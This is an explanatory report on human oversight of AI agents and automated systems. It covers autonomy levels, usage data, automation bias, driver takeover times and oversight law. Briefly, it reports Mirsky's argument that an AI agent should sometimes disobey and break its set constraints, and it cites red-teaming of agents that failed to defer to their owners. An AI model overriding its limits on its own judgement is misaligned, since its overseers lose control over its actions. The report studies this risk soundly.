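Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one of four properties regulators should consider. The others are the complexity of an agent's goals, the generality of its skills, and its "efficacy", meaning how much it can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. They rate efficacy by combining the agent's causal impact with the type of environment (simulated, mediated by humans, or physical). These types need more work, because the purchasing agent, which spends real money without a human intermediary but handles no physical objects, doesn't clearly fit any of them. They are still right to rate efficacy separately, because a fully autonomous agent in a sealed simulation can do less damage than a closely supervised one with a bank account. They do not regard full autonomy as a desirable goal unless developers have wholly contained the system's efficacy,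 robustly aligned the system and significantly limited what it can do.

Mirsky's Level 3 requires the agent to decide for itself when to return control, a skill missing from Feng and colleagues' definitions. Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound on its own but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. Even if a designer writes a rule for calling the surgeon, the robot must still recognise when it applies.

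Mirsky also argues that a good artificial teammate should sometimes disobey, as a guide dog does when its handler tells it to step in front of a car. At Level 4, where the agent works alone within set constraints, disobedience would mean breaking those constraints. For example, a warehouse robot might leave its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. The candle company, though, relies on a spending limit as its main form of control. If its agent may override the limit for good reasons, the company depends on the agent's judgement of what a good reason is.

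Between January and May 2025, Shao, Zope and colleagues asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations how much human involvement they wanted in tasks done on a computer, and asked 52 AI experts how much the same tasks needed. In 45.2% of the occupations, equal partnership was the level workers wanted most often. Workers generally preferred more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The experts did not agree closely with one another, and their ratings scored 0.511 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A level on this scale is therefore an informed opinion, and two competent people may well rate the same task differently.

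### Where people and agents fall on the scales

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the Human Agency Scale to 249,834 conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 25 April and 9 May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis with Clio, a tool in which a language model labels each conversation and groups similar ones. The researchers, who work at Stanford, designed the labels but, to protect users' privacy, saw only the grouped results.

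In 72% of the conversations that received a rating, the human led and the AI assisted (H4). The AI worked alone or with minimal human input (H1 and H2) in 18.2%. That leaves about a tenth for equal partnership and complete human control together. The type of task made a large difference:

| Task | Share at H1 or H2 |
|---|---|
| Making presentation slides | 58.7% |
| Converting document formats | 53.3% |
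| Creating spreadsheets | 42.9% |
| Personal medical guidance | 4.9% |
| Troubleshooting consumer hardware | 4.2% |

Within nearly every type of task, though, conversations covered the whole scale. Some people asking for slides kept close control, while some with high-stakes questions gave up more control than the risk seemed to justify. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that the task and the model do not determine the level of autonomy, although here users chose it through how they wrote and revised their requests.

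The 72% figure covers only consumer chats, so it can't be used to estimate how often people keep control of AI agents. The sample left out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, the products in which Claude acts as an agent. A chatbot normally stops after each answer and waits for the person, which makes it easy for the person to lead. The check on the labels was also limited. For each kind of label, the researchers compared the model's judgement with their own on ten conversations from a separate public collection. The two agreed 56% of the time at first, and the researchers then refined the instructions until the two agreed every time on those conversations.

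The study's other results make it less clear that the human is in charge. In 41% of conversations, users scored at the bottom of the scale for breaking work into steps, because they asked for the entire output at once. Users more often reworked the answer than used it unchanged, but the share who mainly reworked it fell from 60% on consequential tasks to 52% on those with the highest stakes. Between the same two levels, the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao, Zhao and colleagues worry that this shift could weaken oversight where it matters most. It could also mean that people facing an irreversible decision want to understand the answer before doing anything with it. Grouped data cannot show which interpretation is right.

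In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision. That figure was for August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic was reporting on its own operations and used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is best read as the company's estimate.

Even if the estimate is accurate, "leads under supervision" could describe three of Feng and colleagues' roles. The supervisor might be a consultant who shapes the plan, an approver who answers occasional requests, or an observer with a log. It could be fair to hold them responsible for very different things. OpenAI's count of the longer tasks in which people intervened is more useful here, because it measures something supervisors did.

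### How far the comparison with driving holds

Morris and colleagues hoped that their levels would be useful in the way the driving levels have been. Both kinds of scale are meant to define a person's job while a machine is working, but defining the job does not make her able to do it. Software also differs from driving in several ways, most of which make the user's position harder.

Most driving features have a defined domain, such as freeways in dry weather, but agents seldom do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.4 system can do everything alone "in certain circumstances". Those circumstances are easy to picture for a car but much harder for an agent with a web browser, which can end up on any site a link leads to. A company can define a domain for a narrow agent. The candle company, for example, could restrict its agent to buying packaging from known suppliers below a fixed price. But a general-purpose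 agent is appealing because nobody has to list its tasks in advance, and without such a list neither the user nor the agent can tell when it has gone outside its domain.

A car that can't continue can usually pull over, and engineers can design for that. An agent may have no comparably safe way to stop. If the employee switches off the purchasing agent after it has cancelled the old supplier's contract but before it has found a new supplier, the company runs out of boxes. Feng and colleagues list as an open question what should happen after someone uses the off switch. In one respect, though, software is easier to supervise than a car. A driver at highway speed has seconds to respond, while a purchasing agent can usually hold an order until Monday, so an agent that asks before it acts spares its user the rushed takeover that makes Level 3 driving awkward.

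Driving features also change level during a trip, as Nadia's did, but she switched each one on, and the car alerted her when she had to take over. An agent can change level from one action to the next without any signal, as the purchasing agent does whenever an order falls within its $5,000 limit. Tying the level to the situation, as Hasan and colleagues do, is more accurate than giving a whole product one label, but users then have to know their role at every step. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites research by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

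Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI, so a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist agent is that agent's user. Suppose the candle company adds a stock-keeping agent that tells the purchasing agent when to buy and approves what it proposes. The purchasing agent would still be at Level 4, with an approver reviewing every large order, but no human would see those orders. If software cannot hold duties, as Porter and colleagues assume, the company has to trace the chain of requests back until it reaches a person. Driving has no close parallel, because SAE's fallback-ready user is always human.

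The comparison is weakest on requests for help. Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale works only if the agent brings the right decisions to its user, and they concede that an agent may struggle to tell reliably which actions are consequential. The agent therefore needs something like the skill that Mirsky requires at Level 3. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), including Mirsky, gave agents built on current language models access to email, files and a command line, and had researchers try to make them fail. They judged that the agents appeared to act at Mirsky's Level 2, because they carried out sub-tasks on their own but did not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner. The agents did often ask for instructions, so frequent questions do not prove that an agent asks at the right time.

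The candle company could rely on fixed rules, which need no such judgement. A dollar limit works whether or not the agent detects a problem, but it misses any fraud below the limit. An instruction to ask about anything suspicious covers orders of any size, but it would have stopped the $4,800 order only if the agent had identified the supplier as suspicious. Otherwise, the employee named as approver would have received no request and could not fairly be held responsible for the decision.

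## Why a supervising human may not catch the error

Suppose the fraudulent order had cost $5,200 instead of $4,800. The candle company's agent would then have needed the employee's approval, and she would have seen a supplier's name, a price and an approval button. To stop the payment, she has to do four things:

1. Notice that this order differs from the many good ones.
2. Understand what is wrong with it, for example that the supplier has no trading history.
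3. Decide against the agent's recommendation.
4. Act before the money leaves the account.

If she fails at any of these, the payment goes through with her approval on record. *Nominal oversight* is when a person formally reviews or supervises but lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome.

### The job that automation leaves

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the supervisor's job in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who think human operators are unreliable automate as much as they can. The operator is left with whatever they could not work out how to automate, much the same complaint Canellas and Haga later made about Level 2 cars. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

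Those failures tend to be the hard cases, and automation removes the routine work that would have given her practice for them. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. She also takes over when something has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Software companies may be in a similar position, since many of the developers who supervise coding agents learned to program without such tools.

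The supervisor may fail at the first step, which is noticing the error. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had this kind of job. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Plants sometimes made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can also click an approval button without noticing what they are approving.

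Even after noticing a problem, a person needs time to understand it. Operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over suddenly has no such preparation. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A purchasing agent that has been deceived by a fake supplier does not fail obviously, because it presents the order in the same format as every other order and the employee never sees the offers it rejected.

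Bainbridge saw a deeper difficulty when a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator cannot follow the computer's reasoning at its speed, so she can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If people's judgement were good enough for that, the company might not have needed the computer. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", which is closest to true when checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. Her description is too strong when a person can test the result without repeating the work. The employee could telephone the box maker the agent chose, even though she could not compare 300 of them before lunch, and a developer can run a program to see whether it works.

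Recent experiments suggest that AI can weaken programmers' understanding as well as their practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired their grasp of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it did not make them significantly faster. The developers were learning something new, so the result may not apply to a veteran reviewing code in a language she knows well. But reviewers have to read and debug code, and a company that trains its juniors on agents will eventually need some of them as reviewers.

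### Agreeing with a wrong recommendation

A supervisor may have all the information she needs to catch an error and still go along with the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to assume that nothing is wrong when the system gives no alert, instead of checking for oneself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task that required them to watch gauges and respond to events. All the students could see the gauges, which were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect.

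When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. These misses were errors of omission, in which students seemed to take the aid's silence as a sign that all was well. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, which was an error of commission. The participants were not pilots and no lives were at stake, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how often pilots would make these errors in a real cockpit.

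Professionals make the same errors. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious each of 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The researchers had chosen these ratings themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
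|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference to readers' accuracy when the suggestion was right. It helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group then gave the correct rating less than half the time. Nearly a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept from a working product. A radiologist who sees one bad suggestion a month has less reason to be suspicious than these readers did.

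In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for physicians who saw the unaltered recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 21. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI, yet the wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show how much the training helped.

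These experiments are small, and the researchers planted the errors. Still, they affect what a company can fairly conclude when an approver lets a bad recommendation through. If most competent people would have accepted it too, her mistake is better evidence of a problem with the arrangement than with her, but if most would have rejected it, it is fair to ask her why she didn't. A company that has never measured how often its reviewers catch planted errors doesn't know which is the case.

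### Ten seconds at 130 kilometres an hour

Acting in time is a particular problem for drivers of automated cars. *Takeover time* runs from the car's request, or from the hazard if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to resume control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

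The standard deviation describes how far the group averages differ, so it understates how much individual drivers differ. The longest average came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown, so those drivers may not have needed 20 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers generally take longer when they have more time. Drivers use the extra time to check the mirrors and adjust their seats before taking the wheel.

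In direct comparisons, holding a device such as a phone added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time, while a hands-free visual task added 0.29. Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they had to take over than the first. Many of the experiments had people repeat the exercise, which would make the average times shorter than in real life. If Nadia rarely has to take over from her car's traffic-jam feature, each time may be closer to a first attempt.

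Zhang and colleagues warn against using their average takeover times to decide how much time is safe. Nearly all the studies took place in simulators, and the averages left out participants who never responded. Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, including any who have fallen asleep. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, a review of 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving and with a moderate increase in crashes. This correlation may exist partly because people react fastest when a crash is already close.

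Regulators still have to decide how long a driver gets to take over. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets approval requirements for cars that keep their lane automatically on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. SAE would normally place such a feature at Level 3. The regulation first limited these cars to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h. When the car asks the driver to take over, it must keep driving and make its warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop itself, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

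A car covers 16.7 metres a second at 60 km/h and 36.1 metres a second at 130 km/h. If it does not slow down, the distances are as follows:

| Time after the request | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds, the mean in Zhang and colleagues' analysis | 45 m | 98 m |
| 4 seconds, the latest point for a stronger warning | 67 m | 144 m |
| 10 seconds, the earliest start of the stopping manoeuvre | 167 m | 361 m |

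Under the regulation, the car must also aim to brake gently, at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes another 163 metres, so a car whose driver never responds can travel more than half a kilometre after signalling for her help.

Ten seconds is generous compared with an average of 2.72. Of the earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss, one described anything under seven seconds as too little for a fully distracted driver, and another described ten seconds as adequate. But the rule sets only how long the car waits before it starts to stop, and the hazard may be less than ten seconds away. The car can warn the driver early about a motorway exit, but it cannot foresee a load falling from a truck ahead. In that case it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem and, if a collision is imminent, brake or swerve without waiting for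 her.

The regulation therefore depends less on the driver's reflexes than the ten-second figure suggests, which is its main strength. The exception is a severe failure of the car or the system, when the stopping manoeuvre may begin at once, so the driver may have the least time to respond when the car is least able to help her. At Level 2 she has no buffer, because SAE expects her to take over immediately, with or without a warning.

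### Interrupting instead of approving

People can often choose how they supervise software agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission before each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

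Experienced users let Claude work without approving each step, but they also interrupt it more often than beginners do, which suggests they are not simply complacent. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), and more experienced users interrupted around 9%. Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users step in when the agent goes wrong.

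A developer might ask for a change that takes the agent 60 actions, most of them opening files and running tests. If she has to approve every action, she may stop reading long before the end. Approving them all automatically means she can't reject each action before it runs, but she can follow the general direction of the work and may be more likely to stop the agent when it starts rewriting the wrong part of the program.

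The figures make this explanation plausible but do not prove it. They are averages across users, so they do not show whether the people who approve automatically are also the ones who interrupt. Not every interruption is a caught error, either. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each step. The study did not measure how many errors either group missed.

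In a separate sample of individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. These are upper limits, because the AI classifier that produced them sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People thus seem to supervise a smaller share of individual steps as the work gets harder. That could be sensible, since a complex task has too many steps to approve one by one, but more then depends on whether anyone is watching the task as a whole.

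Watching and interrupting works well in programming because a developer can usually test and undo the agent's work before releasing it. But the candle company's agent pays within seconds of choosing a supplier, so even an attentive employee would see the fraudulent payment too late to prevent it. Requiring approval in advance or delaying payment is worth the inconvenience here.

### Twice as much to review

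Even a willing reviewer can run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using data on 196,212 pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

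The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month, when AI was writing about 90% of pull requests. Their total number had grown to 3.1 times the level of early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer had therefore roughly doubled, and the typical pull request had become larger as well. The company relied increasingly on automated review, and human review became thinner:

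| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. She seems to have had a fixed amount of attention and approved the rest without careful reading. She may instead have read them carefully and found nothing to mention, and the data don't show which.

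The code did not get noticeably worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught what people missed, or the human reviews that disappeared may not have been catching much. But He and colleagues point out that their measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems, and that the growing number of pull requests dilutes the share of reversals. They rightly treat the results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limit on what its developers could spend on AI tools.

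*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got such changes through faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Bodkin and colleagues found that human review comments per line of code had declined in leading open-source AI projects as output rose.

If the code is just as good, a company may be right to spend less human time on it. But it should then stop saying that the person who clicks "approve" checked the change. Her name on the record implies that she reviewed it, which she doesn't have time to do on most days.

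### How a more accurate agent can leave more errors

A simple formula shows how volume affects supervision:

missed errors = N × e × (1 − d)

N is the number of cases, e is the share that are wrong, and d is the share of wrong cases the reviewer catches. Suppose the candle company has become a large wholesaler, and one employee spends an eight-hour day approving every order the agent proposes. The company then replaces the agent with one that makes a tenth as many errors per order and handles ten times as many orders. The numbers are invented.

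| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a day (N) | 400 | 4,000 |
| Share that are wrong (e) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Wrong orders a day | 4 | 4 |
| Time for each order | 72 seconds | 7.2 seconds |
| Share of wrong orders she catches (d) | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong orders that get through | 2 | 3.6 |

With the old agent, 1% of the 400 daily orders contain an error and the employee misses half of those, so she approves 2 bad orders a day. With the new agent, only 0.1% of the 4,000 daily orders contain an error, but she misses 90% of those and approves 3.6. She therefore approves 80% more bad orders even though the error rate is a tenth of what it was. To keep the number at 2, she would still have to catch half the errors, with a tenth of the time to check each order.

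The result depends on how far d falls, and nobody has measured that for a job like hers. Some fall is likely, because she has less time for each order and because errors have dropped from one in every 100 orders to one in every 1,000. Bainbridge thought effective watching was impossible in conditions close to these.

Someone who is fairly good at her job can also have a low d, because she catches an error only if she completes all four steps from the start of the section: she must notice, understand, decide and act. If she succeeds at each step 84% of the time, given that she completed the earlier ones, she catches only about half of all errors (0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.50). At 56% for each step, she catches about a tenth.

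Each order is still safer than before. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 now goes wrong despite the review, compared with 5 in 1,000 with the old agent, so the company may be right to switch. But the employee is worse off, because she approves more bad orders and is less likely to catch any given one. The lower error rate doesn't show that it is fair to hold her responsible for the errors that remain.

### Which remedies help

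*Monitoring the supervisor* is the usual remedy in cars. The United Nations requires the car to check that the driver is in her seat, belted and available. She counts as available if she has shown at least two signs of attention in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or deliberately moving her head. Otherwise the car warns her, and after 15 seconds at most it prompts her to take over. It then also turns off any film or game on its own screen. It cannot turn off a phone in her hand, and Zhang and colleagues found that handheld devices caused one of the largest delays in taking over.

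Monitoring a driver, for example with a camera pointed at her face, can keep her eyes on the road but does little to help her decide to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track, with reminders that kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. At the end, an obstacle appeared that the car would not avoid, and 21 of them (28%) crashed into it while looking at it. The researchers had told them about the system's limits and their duty to supervise, but they seem to have expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

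*Forcing an independent judgement* changes how the reviewer makes the decision. She has to commit to an answer before she sees the machine's, wait for the machine's answer, or ask for it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, tested such methods on 199 people making choices about food with advice from a simulated AI. The methods reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than showing an explanation did, but participants liked them less, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. The larger drawback at work would be the time they take. An employee could look up a supplier before seeing the agent's opinion of it if she had 72 seconds, but not if she had 7.2.

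*Making people answer for their decisions* also has some experimental support. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who saw themselves as accountable checked more and showed less automation bias. Naming a responsible person can thus improve supervision as well as decide whom to blame, as long as she has the means to check, including enough time to look at each order, which accountability alone does not give her.

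Bodkin and colleagues build on this in their proposal for *comprehension audits* at companies that develop advanced AI. To keep costs down, independent auditors would check only a sample of the work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They would question the team responsible, much as examiners do in a thesis defence. The team would have to explain the design, the behaviour of the code and the results without help from AI, but not the inner workings of a model that nobody in the industry understands. A team that failed would have to stop work on that part, and hold back any release that depended on it, until it could show that it understood. Nobody has yet tested the idea, and because an audit would come after much of the work, it would help people understand the work more than it would help them act in time.

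To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested *practice*. They could control the plant by hand briefly in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, train on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so she wanted training to teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. The candle company could do something similar by having the employee choose a supplier herself once a week and by occasionally adding a fake offer to her queue. The company could also use the fake offers to measure d.

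*Reserving review for risky cases* reduces the number of cases a person has to check. Suppose the wholesaler's software picks out the 400 riskiest of the 4,000 daily orders, such as those from new suppliers, and approves the rest automatically. The employee again has 72 seconds for each order she sees, and we assume she again catches half of the bad ones. If the 400 include three of the day's four bad orders, she stops 1.5 of them on average, and 2.5 get through instead of 3.6. If the software picks orders no better than chance, the 400 include only 0.4 bad orders on average, she stops 0.2, and 3.8 get through. The 400 must include more than a fifth of the bad orders for her to stop more of them than she would by glancing at all 4,000.

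Whether this works depends on how well the company knows which orders are risky. The original $5,000 limit selected them poorly. As with that limit, the managers have to answer for the bad orders that their rule lets past the employee.

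## What the law accepts as human oversight

Having an employee approve automated decisions costs a company little, and in data protection law it can change which rules apply. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, separates two legal roles of human review. Review helps determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated", and it is also a task that an organisation has to carry out properly. The first role gives companies a reason to add a reviewer, but only the second gives them a reason to make sure the reviewer examines the decisions.

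The order for boxes would hardly raise either issue, because the main rules protect people whom software makes decisions about. Suppose the candle company also uses software in hiring. Four hundred people apply for warehouse jobs, and a tool scores them and recommends whom to reject. A manager confirms all its recommendations in two hours, an average of 18 seconds per applicant.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

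Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result.

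If the manager's click means the rejections are not "solely" automated, none of this applies to them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) points out that any nominal human involvement satisfies the letter of such laws, which may encourage organisations to have someone rubber-stamp decisions. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2018 with guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The EU's highest court first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, as *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) notes, and it took a different approach to the problem.

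### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that tells lenders and other businesses how likely a person is to pay. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not say which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

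The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score is itself a solely automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract.

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, the answer was yes. Article 22 sets three conditions, and the Court took them in turn:

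1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question itself described it as automated.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the Wiesbaden court, a bank that receives too low a score refuses the loan in almost all cases.

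In its defence, SCHUFA assumed that whoever formally refuses the loan makes the decision. The Court thought this would leave a gap in the law's protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score to OQ, because it had decided nothing. The bank had made the decision, but it generally could not explain a score it had not calculated. OQ could have asked both without learning why she didn't get the loan.

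The Court therefore did not have to examine what the bank's employee did, or whether she was attentive. It placed the legally relevant decision earlier, at the point when the outcome was in practice already fixed. This makes the judgment harder to evade than a rule about the quality of review, because a bank cannot avoid it by adding a second signature to a refusal that the score has all but settled. But the Court took the lender's heavy reliance on the score as given and did not say how much independence would be enough, so it is unclear how the judgment applies to a bank that follows the score in 70% of cases.

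Scoring of this kind is now unlawful in the EU unless one of the three exceptions applies. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that the credit agency must comply, not just the lender. The case then went back to Wiesbaden, where the judges had to decide whether German law authorises the scoring. They already doubted that it does, because the German provision regulates the use of a score but not its calculation.

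The candle company's position is similar if an outside firm scores the applicants and the manager almost always follows the score. If the company runs the tool itself, the gap that worried the Court is smaller, because the same organisation produces the score and makes the final decision. The question would then again be whether 18 seconds of a manager's time is enough to keep the decision from being "solely" automated.

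### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". Regulators had been saying this for years. In 2020, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wrote that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a human has merely "rubber-stamped" it.

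The Act also changed the consequences of that finding. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive. A token click is now less likely to exempt a company from the rules, but the company also has less reason to avoid them, because it can often admit that software rejects its applicants and continue, provided it offers the safeguards. That may reduce the temptation to stage a review. The temptation remains strongest for sensitive information such as health data, where a general prohibition still applies, with exceptions.

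The ICO published draft guidance on the new test on 31 March 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the draft's criteria for a meaningful review include that the reviewer has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing or building the system does not count as involvement, because it happens before there is a real decision to influence. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* adds that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

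It is right not to count a system's designers as reviewers of individual cases. The person who chose a cut-off score has influenced every rejection without considering any applicant. She may still have to answer for the cut-off itself, as the candle company's managers do for their $5,000 limit.

The hiring manager could have training and authority and still fail this test for lack of time. It is uncertain how strictly the ICO will apply it. In a draft impact assessment published in May 2026, the ICO refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* expected the final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

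### What the AI Act requires of each company

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a separate duty, but only for "high-risk" systems. It divides the work between the developer (the "provider" in the Act) and the deployer.

The provider's part is in Article 14, which the European Commission publishes in consolidated form. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that fit the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. It can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The people assigned to oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

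- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from this requirement where lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate.

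Under Mishcon de Reya's text of Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". In the hiring example, the toolmaker might comply fully by providing an override button, a clear account of what the scores mean and a warning about overreliance. The candle company could still breach Article 26 by giving its manager one afternoon to review 400 applicants. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, so the dispute would probably be about whether "necessary support" includes time.

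The provision on overreliance, or automation bias, requires only that the provider enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency. A warning on the login screen might satisfy that wording without changing anything, since experiments with trained physicians and carefully instructed drivers give little reason to think that awareness is enough to overcome the bias. The deployer, not the provider, controls the manager's workload, but it has no separate duty to measure how often she misses an error. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that there is still no clear standard for judging whether overseers recognise automation bias or whether oversight as a whole is effective.

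### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026, the EU adopted an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which explains that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were behind schedule. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* gives the new dates, which depend on the annex that covers the system:

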